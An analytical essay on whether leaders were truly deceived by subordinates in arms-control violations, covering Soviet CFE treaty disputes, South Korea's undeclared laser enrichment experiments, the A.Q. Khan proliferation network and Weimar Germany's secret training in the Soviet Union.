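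According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Over my dead body!*, American officials told President Bush that the Soviet figures were 20,000 to 40,000 items too low. Soviet diplomats replied that the army had destroyed, exported or converted more than 4,000 tanks since 1989 and had sent another 8,000 to Asian units or to depots beyond the Urals. The diplomats were mostly right about the totals. By January 1991, according to the same account, American intelligence had cut its estimate of the discrepancy to 2,000 or 3,000 items.

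Moving equipment across the Urals broke no rule, because the treaty did not apply there and nobody had yet signed it. But the move exempted thousands of tanks from inspection and from the treaty's costly destruction procedures.

The other manoeuvre was harder to defend. The General Staff had reassigned three army divisions to the navy and claimed that the treaty did not cover naval units. It also left out armoured vehicles belonging to the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate land-based nuclear missiles. The official American analysis, the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, gives these figures:

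| Force | Tanks | Armoured vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval infantry | 120 | 753 | 234 |
| Coastal defence | 813 | 972 | 846 |
| Strategic Rocket Forces | 0 | 1,701 | 0 |
| Total | 933 | 3,426 | 1,080 |

All 21 other signatories rejected the Soviet argument. Yazov himself came close to undermining it when he told James Woolsey, the American negotiator, that he would have sought a written exemption for such equipment if he had negotiated the treaty (Wilcox, 2020, *The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe and Russian foreign and security policy*). A senior officer claimed that the transfers to coastal defence had begun in 1987, to protect sea lanes. If so, it is odd that Soviet negotiators did not raise the exemption during the talks, despite several chances.

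Wilcox, who used Katayev's papers, concludes that the General Staff deceived the foreign ministry. Shevardnadze apparently first heard the naval argument in December 1990, at a meeting with Baker in Houston. Woolsey remembered him sitting "stone faced" while a general tried to explain it. This suggests that Shevardnadze had not known about the argument, but it relies on Woolsey's interpretation of his expression, and the naval figures had been in the Soviet Union's own data since November.

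Gorbachev knew much more about the equipment beyond the Urals. On 18 September 1990, two months before he signed the treaty, Shevardnadze warned him in writing that the continuing transfer of tanks was becoming one of the main obstacles to it. In October Shevardnadze wrote again to complain about the objections of "military comrades". On 17 December, shortly before resigning, Shevardnadze joined other senior officials in signing a report to Gorbachev which said that the country needed a reserve of equipment in the east because NATO would otherwise have an advantage of 1.4 to 1.

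Less than two months later, the remaining signatories approved instructions for the new foreign minister, Alexander Bessmertnykh. If Baker raised the subject, Bessmertnykh was to say, falsely, that the Soviet Union did not intend to create a strategic reserve beyond the Urals. The officials who drafted these instructions had already told Gorbachev the truth about the reserve.

Wilcox's evidence doesn't establish whether Gorbachev knew about the naval divisions before he signed the treaty, so the generals may have concealed them from him at first. They were open about the matter by 4 March 1991, when Yazov wrote to him defending the exemption and warning that giving it up would add 3,439 items to the 19,700 that the Soviet Union already had to destroy. Civilian support for the treaty was also weak. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Ambassador Grinevsky on Soviet Negotiations*, the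 chief Soviet negotiator recalls that only Shevardnadze really supported it.

Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, wrote in December 1990 that the Soviet Defence Ministry was "acting largely on its own", without the foreign ministry's knowledge or agreement. He was probably right about the foreign ministry. But the General Staff took orders from Gorbachev, not from Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze, so the military could have hidden its actions from Shevardnadze without defying Gorbachev.

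The way the dispute ended supports this. The United States refused to ratify the treaty, and Baker told Bessmertnykh, "Twenty-two countries have signed this treaty, and only one has changed the rules." In May 1991 Gorbachev sent General Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the General Staff, to Washington. According to Lunev's *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security*, Moiseyev had orders not to come home without a solution. Lunev, a former colonel in Soviet military intelligence, may have embellished this. He also writes that Yazov refused to give way except "over his dead body", a phrase the American account attributes to Woolsey.

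Whatever his exact orders, Moiseyev brought new proposals, and on 14 June the Soviet Union made a legally binding statement. The naval units kept their equipment, but Moscow had to remove an equal number of items from its other forces. It could meet part of this requirement by modifying 753 armoured carriers into a type the treaty did not limit. The rocket forces' vehicles got a separate ceiling. Moscow also made a political pledge to destroy or convert at least 6,000 tanks, 7,000 artillery pieces and 1,500 armoured vehicles beyond the Urals. Neither side had to abandon its interpretation of the treaty.

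The General Staff held out for six months but settled within weeks once Gorbachev made its own chief responsible for finding a solution. Gorbachev could perhaps have done this in December.

### South Korea's laser experiments

On 23 August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute had enriched uranium in 2000, and that the government had only recently found out. The scientists vaporised uranium metal and used lasers tuned to give an electric charge only to atoms of uranium-235, the kind used in bombs. Charged plates can then collect those atoms.

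The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) reports that the scientists used 3.5 kg of natural uranium and produced 200 milligrams of enriched uranium, which averaged 10.2 percent uranium-235 and peaked at 77 percent. It contained about 20 milligrams of uranium-235, whereas a bomb needs many kilograms. The inspectors counted at least ten related experiments between 1993 and 2000. The South Korean government said that about 14 scientists took part and that only the institute's president had authorised the work.

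It is plausible that South Korea's leaders really didn't know about the enrichment. The scientists already had the lasers for a lawful project on other metals, so they may not have needed to ask a minister for money. The government also had a good reputation to lose, and the Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures* notes that most analysts had expected it to rein in such scientists for that reason. Seoul itself reported the enrichment, within three months of the date it gave for discovering it.

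Seoul had been much less helpful before then. It refused IAEA requests to visit the institute's laser centre in December 2002 and April 2003. In March 2004 it let inspectors in but would not let them take samples, and it continued to say that the laser program used no nuclear material. Officials who trusted their scientists might have refused the early visits on principle, because the agreement giving inspectors wider access only came into force in February 2004. Refusing samples is more suspicious, because it suggests that somebody between the laboratory and the IAEA may have known what they would contain, three months before the government says it found out.

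Seoul used the same excuse for older experiments. In April and May 1982, scientists at a research reactor in the capital dissolved irradiated uranium to study how to separate plutonium from it. South Korea's accounts for 31 May still listed the material as inside the reactor. The next year, South Korea reported the material as a discarded assembly that had never been irradiated. IAEA samples from 1997 contained traces of plutonium, but Seoul did not admit to the experiment until March 2004. The government's claim of ignorance is harder to believe for work spread over two decades than for a single experiment, although all of this work was small in scale.

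Kerr, in *IAEA Probes Seoul's Nuclear Program*, cites a diplomatic source in Vienna who doubted Seoul's claim because the scientists had worked in government facilities. This objection is weak, since an agency hiding work from its ministers would be likely to do it in a state laboratory. Kerr also reports an interview that lends the claim some support. In September 2004 the institute's president, Chang In-soon, told the Washington Post that none of the uranium was enriched much above the average level, two weeks after his own government had given the IAEA the 77 percent figure. If he was still playing down the results then, he could have misled ministers earlier.

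When the IAEA's board ended its discussion on 26 November 2004, it called South Korea's failure to report the work "of serious concern" but noted that the quantities were not significant and that nothing indicated the experiments had continued (IAEA, 2004). The board did not decide who in Seoul had known. Ministers probably did not order the laser experiments, but some officials may have learned of them earlier than the government admitted.

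### Why accusers accept the excuse

A government that blames subordinates or predecessors can end a violation without admitting that its present leader lied. Brezhnev and Ustinov were dead by 1989 and could not respond. The Soviet leadership cared about appearances even in private. Karpov told Burns in 1988 that if Moscow conceded on the radar, the Americans should not "rub its nose in it".

The accusing government often wants a face-saving way to settle the dispute too. In 1988 American officials considered letting Moscow dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar, salvage some of its investment and receive a joint statement about the ABM Treaty, according to the Office of the Historian's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*. During the dispute over conventional forces, the Bush administration could criticise the Soviet position and still negotiate with Gorbachev because it blamed the General Staff.

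In 2004 the United States wanted the IAEA to refer Iran to the Security Council for secret nuclear work that included laser enrichment. Kerr reports that the State Department did not regard South Korea's experiments as "nuclear weapons activities", while one of its senior officials, John Bolton, promised not to apply a double standard. A story about curious scientists made it easier to treat an ally gently. (Washington also relied on Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, when he denied knowing about A.Q. Khan's nuclear sales.)

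People who dislike an agreement tend to blame the other country's leader when it is violated. American hardliners took the Krasnoyarsk radar as evidence that the Kremlin wanted to be able to fight a nuclear war. In June 1986 the CIA correctly reported that it was an early-warning radar and that the Soviets chose the site to save money and be near transport, but the agency kept this report secret until 2000.

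A claim that an institution misled its leaders may appeal even to that institution's admirers. After Shevardnadze resigned, some Soviet press reports credited the General Staff with a clever operation to "repair the errors of diplomacy" by moving the tanks. The armed forces denied it.

Because so many people are ready to tell or accept this story, a leader's denial is very weak evidence. Suppose that 95 percent of deceived leaders would deny knowing about a violation, and 90 percent of guilty ones would too. Someone who initially thought a leader equally likely to be deceived or guilty should raise their estimate that he was deceived from 50 to only 51 percent after hearing the denial. If 60 percent of deceived leaders would promptly open the site to foreign inspectors, but only 15 percent of guilty ones would, seeing a leader do so should raise that estimate from 50 to 80 percent. These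 numbers are invented, but they illustrate why behaviour that would harm a guilty leader more than an innocent one is better evidence than anything he says.

### How to prepare a denial in advance

A leader who expects to need an excuse can arrange one when the prohibited work begins. He makes his wishes known without signing anything. A subordinate approves the details, so no written order comes from the leader. The project gets a lawful purpose, preferably a real one, and the few people who know its other purpose leave it out of their reports. If the work is discovered, the leader can truthfully say that nobody told him.

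The Soviet Union said the Krasnoyarsk radar was for tracking objects in space. Krepon calls this story "not entirely false", and according to Podvig, Soviet planners did want their early-warning radars to track objects in space. A diplomat could therefore repeat the story without knowing that it was misleading. But it protected the Soviet Union against foreign accusations, not Brezhnev against his own subordinates, because his government had approved the radar.

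There is no direct evidence that any South Korean minister wanted the experiments. The authorisation stopped at the institute's president and the lasers had a lawful use, which would have made it easy for ministers to deny the work. But a director who never asked permission would have left the same evidence. The lack of an order should not count as proof of a hidden one, because no leader could then show that he was innocent.

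### Signs of real ignorance

The most useful sign that a leader was misled is a false report addressed to him. An agency hiding a program from him has to give him false information, such as an incomplete inventory or a made-up completion date. If he has arranged not to know, nobody needs to deceive him, and investigators will tend to find gaps in the files rather than false reports. Zaikov's 1990 letter to Gorbachev about biological weapons contained false claims, so Gorbachev was at least partly deceived about them. The papers he received about the reserve beyond the Urals were frank, so he can't claim he didn't know about it.

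The size of a violation also affects how believable the leader's claim is. A director can fairly easily hide 200 milligrams of uranium from a minister, but nobody could hide a billion-ruble building that foreign governments had been complaining about for years. A leader who claims not to have understood it has to explain why he didn't ask.

An excuse with names and dates is more credible than a vague one, because investigators can test it. Shevardnadze said only that learning the truth "took some time", which nobody could disprove. South Korea's government said it learned of the work in June 2004, and it named the institute and the official who had approved it. An earlier email or budget request about the work, found in a minister's office, would disprove that claim.

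A leader who has just discovered that his officials lied to him can be expected to want to know what else they are hiding, send in people from outside the agency, and disclose more than his accusers already know. South Korea did some of this by giving inspectors access to scientists, records and dismantled equipment, but its August declaration left out some of its work on converting uranium to metal, which the IAEA found for itself. The Soviet leadership did much less about the radar and continued to bargain over a violation that Katayev had already acknowledged.

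Dismissals and trials are less convincing evidence that a leader was misled than they seem. A leader can dismiss a subordinate who followed his wishes, then look after him in return for his silence. He takes a much greater risk if he lets foreign investigators question that subordinate alone.

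## Did A.Q. Khan sell nuclear technology on his own, or for Pakistan's army and state?

Abdul Qadeer Khan ran the laboratory that enriched uranium for Pakistan's bomb. Between 1987 and 2003, he and his partners supplied Iran, North Korea and Libya with centrifuges, the fast-spinning cylinders that enrich uranium. Libya also received a bomb design. To be unaware of these transfers, Pakistan's generals would have had to miss far more than the 200 milligrams of enriched uranium that South Korea's ministers could plausibly have missed. In February 2004, Khan confessed on television that he had started the transfers himself, and Pakistan's military ruler, General Pervez Musharraf, pardoned him. In 2008, Khan retracted the confession and accused the army.

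### Which countries broke a treaty

Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it had made no commitment under the treaty not to share its nuclear technology. Clary (2004), in *Dr. Khan's Nuclear WalMart*, concludes that Pakistan broke no law by sharing the technology, although officials in Islamabad said the scientists had broken Pakistani law.

The buyers committed the treaty breaches. Iran and Libya had joined the treaty as non-nuclear states and hid nuclear work they should have declared to the IAEA. North Korea was also a party until 2003, and its enrichment effort also violated the Agreed Framework, its 1994 deal with the United States. The UN Security Council partly addressed sales like Khan's in April 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires every state to control exports of nuclear technology.

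If Pakistan had been a party to the treaty, the sales Khan made as head of a state laboratory would probably have counted as Pakistan's own acts, whoever had approved them. It would have been harder to hold Pakistan responsible for deals he made from Dubai after he lost that job.

### A laboratory that answered only to the president

Khan was working for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment company, when India tested a nuclear device in 1974. He wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, offering to help. He left Urenco in 1976, taking stolen centrifuge designs and, perhaps more usefully, a list of 100 companies that supplied the parts. He bought what he needed through middlemen and front companies. British and American officials were already finding traces of Pakistan's secret purchasing organisations in late 1978, according to the Wilson Center's *U.S. and British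 Combined to Delay Pakistani Nuclear Weapons Program in 1978-1981*.

*A.Q. Khan and onward proliferation from Pakistan*, a chapter in a 2007 dossier from the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London research institute, gives the fullest account of what Khan did next. Bhutto ran the bomb program personally. He set up a small office to solve the scientists' funding and security problems, but it had no power to regulate them. General Zia ul-Haq, who overthrew Bhutto in 1977, worried about foreign spies and divided the program into more compartments to keep it secret. After that, only the president could question what Khan imported or exported.

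Zia also set A.Q. Khan against Munir Ahmad Khan, the head of the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, as Arms Control Wonk (2012) recounts from a history of the program by Feroz Hassan Khan. The rivalry made A.Q. Khan more secretive, partly because he didn't want the commission to know what he was doing. Zia had renamed the laboratory Khan Research Laboratories (KRL), and it employed at least 20 journalists to promote itself and disparage its rival. It moved into bomb design, and later into missiles, mines and electronics. The government encouraged side businesses so that KRL would need less state money, which gave A.Q. Khan an income that no finance minister controlled.

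KRL's guards reported to Khan, and their job was to keep foreign spies out. The army appointed officers who were close to retirement and hoped for a comfortable job afterwards. Clary adds that four Pakistani agencies screened ordinary staff in the nuclear establishment, but each organisation vouched for its own top officials, so Khan vouched for himself.

By the mid-1980s Khan was moving to a better centrifuge, the P-2. Its rotor was made of a very strong steel and could spin twice as fast as the aluminium rotor of the older P-1. The switch left him with surplus P-1 machines and parts. He also ordered more components than Pakistan needed, and nobody seems to have noticed. He had suppliers and agents abroad, and needed only customers for the surplus. Pakistan was also handling secret arms shipments for the war in Afghanistan, so its customs officers were used to letting crates through without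 inspection.

### Iran

Iran approached Pakistan's government first. According to officials close to Zia, he told his nuclear managers to "play around" with the Iranians without giving them anything that mattered. He wanted good relations with Tehran without trouble from Washington, which was giving Pakistan military aid.

In Dubai in 1987, Iranian officials met two of Khan's agents, an Indian-born computer trader and his Sri Lankan nephew, Buhary Syed Ali Tahir. The agents offered a handwritten one-page list of goods, from a single disassembled centrifuge to the materials for 2,000. Iran reportedly paid $3 million for part of the list and used the network's supplier contacts to buy other items itself. At that meeting or later, Iran also received 15 pages on casting uranium metal into hemispheres, which are a bomb component.

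Tahir made a larger offer in 1993. Iran paid another $3 million as a first instalment, and its merchant ships began collecting parts for 500 P-1 centrifuges early in 1994. Iran also received drawings for the P-2 centrifuge. The P-1 parts were second-hand and still carried traces of highly enriched uranium from Pakistan, which IAEA inspectors later used to disprove Iran's claim that it had made them at home. Iran admits to 13 meetings with the network between 1994 and 1999. Tahir told the IAEA that three complete P-2 machines followed in 1997, but Iran denies receiving any.

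If Zia's aides are right, the 1987 sale fairly clearly defied his order. But they had an obvious interest in clearing him, and his instruction to "play around" with the customer left his staff some discretion.

After Zia died in August 1988, the new army chief, General Mirza Aslam Beg, openly favoured an alliance with Iran against American power. Two former American officials say he threatened to give Iran nuclear technology if Washington cut off arms sales. Two unnamed Pakistani officials say that in 1989 Iran's president asked Prime Minister Benazir Bhutto to approve a nuclear deal that Beg had started, and that she refused. Beg denies authorising any transfers and says the Iranians approached Bhutto. By several accounts, Beg's successor agreed in 1991 to trade nuclear weapons technology for oil, but the prime minister and president then told Iran that Pakistan would not go through with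 it.

These stories make it hard to say who Pakistan's leader was. Between 1988 and 1999 the president, the prime minister and the army chief shared power and undermined one another, so an army chief could encourage what a prime minister had forbidden. The IISS found no evidence that any of them gave Khan a clear directive. Sales to Iran grew after Beg had retired, when Bhutto was back in office. She reportedly knew of nuclear discussions with Iran in both her terms, but that does not mean she approved a shipment.

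Khan's agents also approached Iraq, which had recently fought an eight-year war with Iran. In 1990 an intermediary offered Iraqi intelligence enrichment technology and bomb designs for $5 million in advance plus a 10 percent commission. Iraq's nuclear chief suspected a sting, and the 1991 Gulf War ended the matter. Supplying both Iran and Iraq would be easier to explain as a pursuit of profit than as Pakistani foreign policy.

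### North Korea

Khan's dealings with North Korea are the hardest to explain as private business, because the state was already trading with it. Pakistan wanted the No-dong, a missile that could carry a nuclear warhead 1,000 to 1,500 km. Bhutto visited Pyongyang in December 1993 and secured the technology. Two years later the countries apparently agreed on 12 to 25 missiles, with deliveries from 1996 or 1997. KRL was responsible for this type of missile, so Khan had official reasons to send planes between the two countries.

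From the late 1990s Khan also sent centrifuges to North Korea. Musharraf wrote in his 2006 memoir that the country got nearly two dozen P-1 and P-2 machines, a flow meter, special oils and visits to secret plants. A year earlier he had put the number of centrifuges at "probably a dozen". Either number was far too few to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, but enough for North Korea to copy the machines. Khan's foreign partners apparently took no part in these transfers.

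Nobody has published evidence that North Korea paid Khan. Many analysts therefore think Pakistan's leaders approved a trade of the centrifuges for North Korean missiles. In 1996 Pakistan had enough foreign currency for only three weeks of imports, and a senior North Korean defector said the two countries made such a deal that summer.

Pakistan says it paid North Korea $210 million in cash for the missiles. It could have afforded that, since it imported $819 million of arms in 1995–96. Clary adds that by 1997 Pakistan already had better missiles from China. But a desire for money does not by itself explain why Khan apparently gave North Korea his centrifuges for nothing when he charged Iran and Libya millions. The IISS suggests that he wanted to speed up work on the missile so that KRL could test its version before the rival Atomic Energy Commission had one ready. This is plausible, and it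 would make the transfer a product of competition between two state laboratories.

*Closure of the Pakistan-Based A. Q. Khan Network Case* (Mishra, 2006) summarises a February 2004 Washington Post report that Khan told investigators three successive army chiefs, Abdul Waheed, Jehangir Karamat and Musharraf, knew and approved of his nuclear dealings with North Korea. Current and former officers strongly deny this. General Khalid Kidwai, who headed the army's nuclear planning staff, said that senior commanders knew nothing until 2000.

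Musharraf's own memoir makes Kidwai's date hard to believe. He writes that early in 1999, as army chief, he discovered that North Korean nuclear experts disguised as missile engineers had received secret briefings at KRL. He asked Khan, who denied it. The army's most senior commander therefore had specific grounds for suspicion at least a year before Kidwai says any suspicion arose.

### Libya

Libyan intelligence contacted Khan in 1997 and met him and Tahir in Istanbul. Khan's network sent Libya 20 complete P-1 centrifuges and most of the parts for another 200, and in 2000 it added two used P-2 machines as samples. Libya then ordered 10,000 P-2s. Each has about 100 parts, so the network had to find or make roughly a million components.

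Libya's order was too large for KRL to fill from its surplus. Tahir hired a Malaysian engineering firm, which made 14 types of component. Former contractors of South Africa's abandoned bomb program built pipework that filled 11 shipping containers. Workshops in Turkey assembled motors, and the goods went through Dubai. Khan suggested that the Libyans disguise their centrifuge halls as goat or camel farms.

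The network also promised 20 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, and delivered less than two. American analysts think it came from North Korea, because they found traces of plutonium on a container and matched suspicious bank transfers. The IAEA tested less extensively and did not find the same traces. In late 2001 or early 2002, Libya received drawings for a Chinese bomb from the 1960s. The set arrived in a bag from an Islamabad dry cleaner, with some key drawings missing.

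Libya paid at least $100 million over six years, or about $17 million a year. That is roughly 0.6 percent of Pakistan's defence budget of around $3 billion. Pakistan would have risked its new alliance with Washington after the attacks of 11 September 2001 for very little. It also had no military or ideological tie to Libya at the time, and it would be odd for a government to include a bomb design as an extra.

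No report names a general who approved the Libyan sales. But the first centrifuges left Pakistan while Khan still ran KRL, and the copied bomb documents seem to have passed through his laboratory. Even if the state did not make these sales, it failed to guard its own nuclear equipment and documents.

### From dismissal to confession

Musharraf took power in a coup in October 1999. According to his memoir, he later ordered a search of a chartered plane that was going to North Korea to collect missiles, after a report that it would carry "irregular" cargo for Khan. The searchers found nothing because somebody had warned Khan's people. On 27 March 2001 Musharraf removed Khan from KRL. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn, citing the Washington Post, reports that American officials had persuaded him that Khan was "leading a secret life".

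After Musharraf removed Khan from his laboratory, Khan became a nominal adviser and moved the network's base to Dubai. He kept his passport, partners and stock. The network's business with Libya grew, and the bomb design and most of the P-2 parts arrived there after his dismissal. Khan also reportedly visited North Korea again in June 2002. It is difficult to see why a leader who suspected Khan of selling nuclear secrets would not at least watch where he went.

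In October 2003 American, British, German and Italian authorities diverted the BBC China, a German-registered ship bound for Libya, to the Italian port of Taranto. They removed five containers of centrifuge parts made in Malaysia but missed the Turkish parts, which went on to Tripoli. In December Libya renounced its weapons programs and gave up its documents. Colin Powell, then secretary of state, recalled telling Musharraf that the United States would go public within a few weeks. SpaceWar's *Khan Network Can Regroup Warns Report* quotes him as saying, "The next thing we knew, A.Q. Khan had been put in custody."

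On 3 February 2004, the Washington Post reported that Khan had implicated the army chiefs. The next day, he told the nation that the activities were "invariably initiated at my behest", that he had acted in good faith, and that his subordinates had only followed his orders. Musharraf pardoned him and kept him under house arrest. In May 2006, Pakistan declared the case closed.

Khan retracted the confession in 2008. According to an Associated Press story carried by Fox News, he said the army had supervised a shipment of used P-1 centrifuges to North Korea on a North Korean plane in 2000, and that it must have had Musharraf's consent. He said he had taken the blame because people persuaded him it was in the national interest and promised him freedom in return. Musharraf's spokesman called this "all lies and false statements".

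Neither Khan's confession nor his retraction is strong evidence by itself. He confessed in custody with a pardon on offer, and he retracted while his lawyer was asking a court to end his detention. His claim about the plane is more useful because it is specific enough to check against airport records and the army's orders for that year, but Pakistan has published neither.

### Four answers, sale by sale

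Christopher Clary, an American analyst, wrote in 2004 that neither the rogue scientist explanation nor the state conspiracy explanation "makes coherent sense". In his December 2005 master's thesis, *The A. Q. Khan network causes and implications*, he argued that Khan was "largely a rogue actor outside of state oversight". According to Dawn, which quotes the thesis, he reasoned that the dangers to Pakistan were "too great, the benefits too small", and that bank accounts showed Khan and his associates had profited. One of his advisers was Feroz Hassan Khan, a retired Pakistani brigadier who had worked on the army's nuclear planning staff, so Clary probably had unusually good access to how the system's own officers thought it worked.

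The IISS dossier describes Khan's dealings as ranging from state-backed purchasing for Pakistan's own bomb to the almost entirely private Libyan deal. Its editor, Mark Fitzpatrick, told Dawn that Beg had "encouraged" the sales, but said his team did not think Pakistan had sold the technology to pay for its own program.

Hassan Abbas, a former Pakistani police officer who took part in an investigation of Khan, also divides responsibility in a book reviewed in Open Magazine's *The Paradoxical State*. He thinks the army favoured the early sales to Iran and the state arranged a barter with North Korea in 1994. He thinks Khan made the later sales to both countries, and all the sales to Libya, on his own.

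Mishra, writing for an Indian defence institute, finds it inconceivable that Khan could have moved nuclear equipment out of army-guarded sites without official approval.

| Transfer | Clary | IISS | Abbas | Mishra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, late 1980s | Khan | No clear order, but Beg under suspicion | Beg and like-minded officers favoured it | Officials must have approved |
| Iran, mid-1990s | Khan | No clear order | Khan | KRL's head of security helped |
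| North Korea | Khan | Leaders probably knew | State barter, then Khan | Army knew |
| Libya | Khan | Almost wholly private | Khan and foreign partners | State agencies share the blame |

The dates are a problem for Abbas's account of Iran, because Zia still led the army when the Dubai deal was made in 1987. But Beg was already the army's second in command, so he could have helped. All three Western-based accounts attribute the deliveries of 1994 and 1995 mainly to Khan. Iran and Pakistan were backing opposite sides in Afghanistan at the time, and it is hard to see why the army would have armed a rival. Mishra reports that KRL's head of security, a brigadier, helped with those shipments. But the brigadier answered to Khan, so his help is better evidence that Khan controlled his guards than that Khan was acting under the army chief.

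The case that Khan acted alone is weak for North Korea. The missile trade was official, the army needed the missiles, and Musharraf was suspicious by early 1999 at the latest. Abbas dates the barter to 1994, which doesn't fit well with the other accounts, in which the centrifuges started leaving around 1997. But leaders may have agreed to a swap years before Khan delivered his side of it. Even if they never did, they could easily have learned that the planes also carried centrifuges. So Pakistan's leaders at least tolerated this violation of North Korea's commitments, and possibly ordered it.

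The Libyan case is nearly the opposite. The money was trivial for a state, the factories were outside Pakistan, and no Pakistani leader had an obvious reason to want the deal. Khan probably hid these sales from the country's leaders. But Musharraf had less excuse for not knowing about the sales from 2001 to 2003 than in earlier years, because by then he had dismissed Khan, partly over suspicions about his foreign dealings.

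The best support for Mishra's view comes from the IISS, which thinks that Pakistani air force transports, or planes from companies connected to the air force, probably carried some of the equipment to North Korea. Military flights need crews, fuel and clearances, so some officers must have known about each flight, though not necessarily what was in the crates. Kampani, in *Nuclear Watch—Pakistan*, reports that in the view of Pakistani observers, the laboratories answered to the army only in name until the 1998 nuclear tests, and the army cared about getting a bomb but not about how. If so, a pilot would have had no reason to question a crate from KRL.

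Musharraf never let foreign investigators question Khan alone. This would normally be strong evidence that Khan had not deceived him, but Khan also knew the secrets of Pakistan's own bomb and of Chinese help with it, so even an innocent government would have kept the CIA away from him. According to Mishra, this is why Chinese officials urged Musharraf to end the affair.

### What newer records and retired spies add

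On 16 September 2005, President George W. Bush told Vladimir Putin that he kept pressing Musharraf to pass on what Khan and his associates had told their questioners. "Either he's getting nothing, or he's not being forthcoming," Bush said, according to the transcript quoted in Firstpost's *'Junta with nuclear weapons'* (2025). The National Security Archive (2025), an American research group, obtained transcripts of Bush's talks with Putin by suing the US government and published them in December 2025.

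Nineteen months after the confession, the official position was that Pakistan was sharing its findings and Washington was satisfied. In private, the American president could not tell whether Musharraf was withholding answers or had failed to get any. The transcript shows that the United States had accepted Musharraf's story without verifying it, though it does not show that he was guilty.

James Lawler, a retired CIA officer who led operations against the network, gave an interview a month earlier. According to NDTV's *Ex CIA Spy Reveals How Nuclear Scientist Had Pak Generals*, he said that Khan had "certain Pakistani generals and leaders on his payroll" but that this did not make the sales state policy. Paid officers could have cleared flights and warned Khan about the search in 2000 without any order from the top. Bribery would also fit the IISS's account that KRL's security staff were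 promised money and privileges. But in NDTV's account, Lawler names nobody and offers no documents, so his claim makes corruption more likely without showing who knew about which sale.

Lawler also described how the CIA director, George Tenet, showed Musharraf the evidence against Khan. Rediff's *I'm going to kill that son of a* (2025) takes its headline from Musharraf's angry reply. His anger is poor evidence that he was surprised, because he had questioned Khan in 1999 and dismissed him in 2001. If he already knew, he may have been angry that the secret was out.

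The documents that could settle more of this are probably still secret. *U.S. Efforts to Turn Libya and Dismantle the A.Q. Khan Nuclear Proliferation* (Pan and Fly, 2009) is a handover file that two White House officials prepared for the next administration. It lists two chronologies of the network and a 2008 paper on what to do about Khan, all of which remain classified. An American briefing from October 2004 in the same file is open, and it notes that Pakistan had charged nobody.

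### Reforms that put the army in charge

Pakistan began tightening its controls before the scandal broke. After the 1998 tests, it created a National Command Authority to supervise the laboratories, the armed forces and nuclear policy. The army's Strategic Plans Division, set up in 1999 and headed by Kidwai, did the daily work. These bodies did not stop Khan straight away, since the search that found nothing and Libya's order for 10,000 centrifuges both date from 2000. KRL got a director who could not claim to have given Pakistan the bomb only after Khan was removed.

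In 2007, Dawn reported, Pakistan's Foreign Office cited the country's command structure and new export controls as proof that the problem was over. Fitzpatrick called the command system "very strong". The reforms moved power from a scientist to the army, and they make it less likely that another scientist could sell nuclear technology on his own. But if generals approved the North Korean transfer, the reforms gave the people responsible for it more control over what leaves the country.

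Pakistan did little to deter imitators. Fitzpatrick (2007), in *Nuclear Black Markets*, told the US Congress that Pakistan had prosecuted nobody and that only a handful of some 40 publicly identified associates around the world were in prison. In some countries the network had broken no law. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 was meant to close these legal gaps, but it has no verification, and Fitzpatrick called most governments' efforts to implement it feeble.

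### Why outsiders accepted the story

The United States needed Musharraf because Pakistan was helping American forces in Afghanistan against al-Qaeda and held the files on Khan's other customers. Accusing him of lying might have ended Pakistan's cooperation on both, and might have weakened him in an army that included officers with Islamist sympathies. Clary argued at the time that the United States could manage the problem of Pakistan but not solve it, and recommended that it keep working with Musharraf.

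Some independent analysts also believed all or most of the official story. Dawn reported that the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, had concluded that Pakistan's government "was not directing this network" and that the network was "essentially a criminal operation". The institute added that investigators had not yet worked out how far Pakistani officials were involved, but the government tended to quote only the conclusion that favoured it. According to another chapter of the IISS dossier, Pakistan maintained that its governments had not known the true extent of Khan's activities and had overlooked his corruption because of who he was. Pakistan thus admitted tolerating his corruption, though not the sales.

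Blaming one greedy scientist spared the American and British governments awkward questions about their own failures, which a full inquiry would have exposed. The journalists Douglas Frantz and Catherine Collins argue in a book on the network that the United States acted too late. Frantz told a radio program carried by Connecticut Public (2011) that the CIA had been following Khan's trade for more than 30 years. In 2000 Atif Amin, a British customs investigator, found evidence that the network was supplying Libya, and MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had him taken off the case, according to Dawn. MI6 may have wanted to protect a larger operation, but the network went on selling to Libya for three more years.

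## Have agencies in elected governments kept banned weapons work from their leaders?

Agencies in Germany, the United States and South Africa did banned or disputed weapons work in secret, even though journalists, auditors and opposition politicians could ask what they were doing. That scrutiny ought to make elected governments safer than the Soviet Union, which had no free press until the late 1980s, or Pakistan, which generals ruled for part of the time Khan worked there. Senior politicians often knew much more about the secret work than the public did. The clearest case of disobedience involved a few grams of poison kept in a CIA storeroom.

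### German officers in the Soviet Union

The 1919 Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's army to 100,000 men and banned the country from having tanks, military aircraft, submarines and poison gas. General Hans von Seeckt, who led the army from 1920 to 1926, wanted a training site that Allied inspectors could not visit, and Soviet Russia offered one. German pilots began training at Lipetsk, south of Moscow, in 1925. The army later added a tank school near Kazan and a site for testing poison gas.

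Otto Gessler was Germany's defence minister from 1920 to January 1928 and served under seven chancellors, so an officer could expect to outlast an unsympathetic chancellor. Several chancellors, however, were sympathetic. Joseph Wirth, chancellor in 1921 and 1922, helped find money for the banned work in Russia. Gustav Stresemann, chancellor in 1923 and then foreign minister until 1929, also knew about it. Nearly every German party resented the treaty, so politicians had little to gain from enforcing it.

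The civilians could remove a general. In October 1926 Gessler forced Seeckt out, though for letting a grandson of the former emperor take part in army manoeuvres, not for the banned weapons work. That December the Manchester Guardian reported on the army's dealings with Russia, and Philipp Scheidemann, a Social Democrat and former head of government, denounced them in the Reichstag, the German parliament. Chancellor Wilhelm Marx's government lost a confidence vote the next day, but Marx was chancellor again by the end of January, and the flying school stayed open until 1933.

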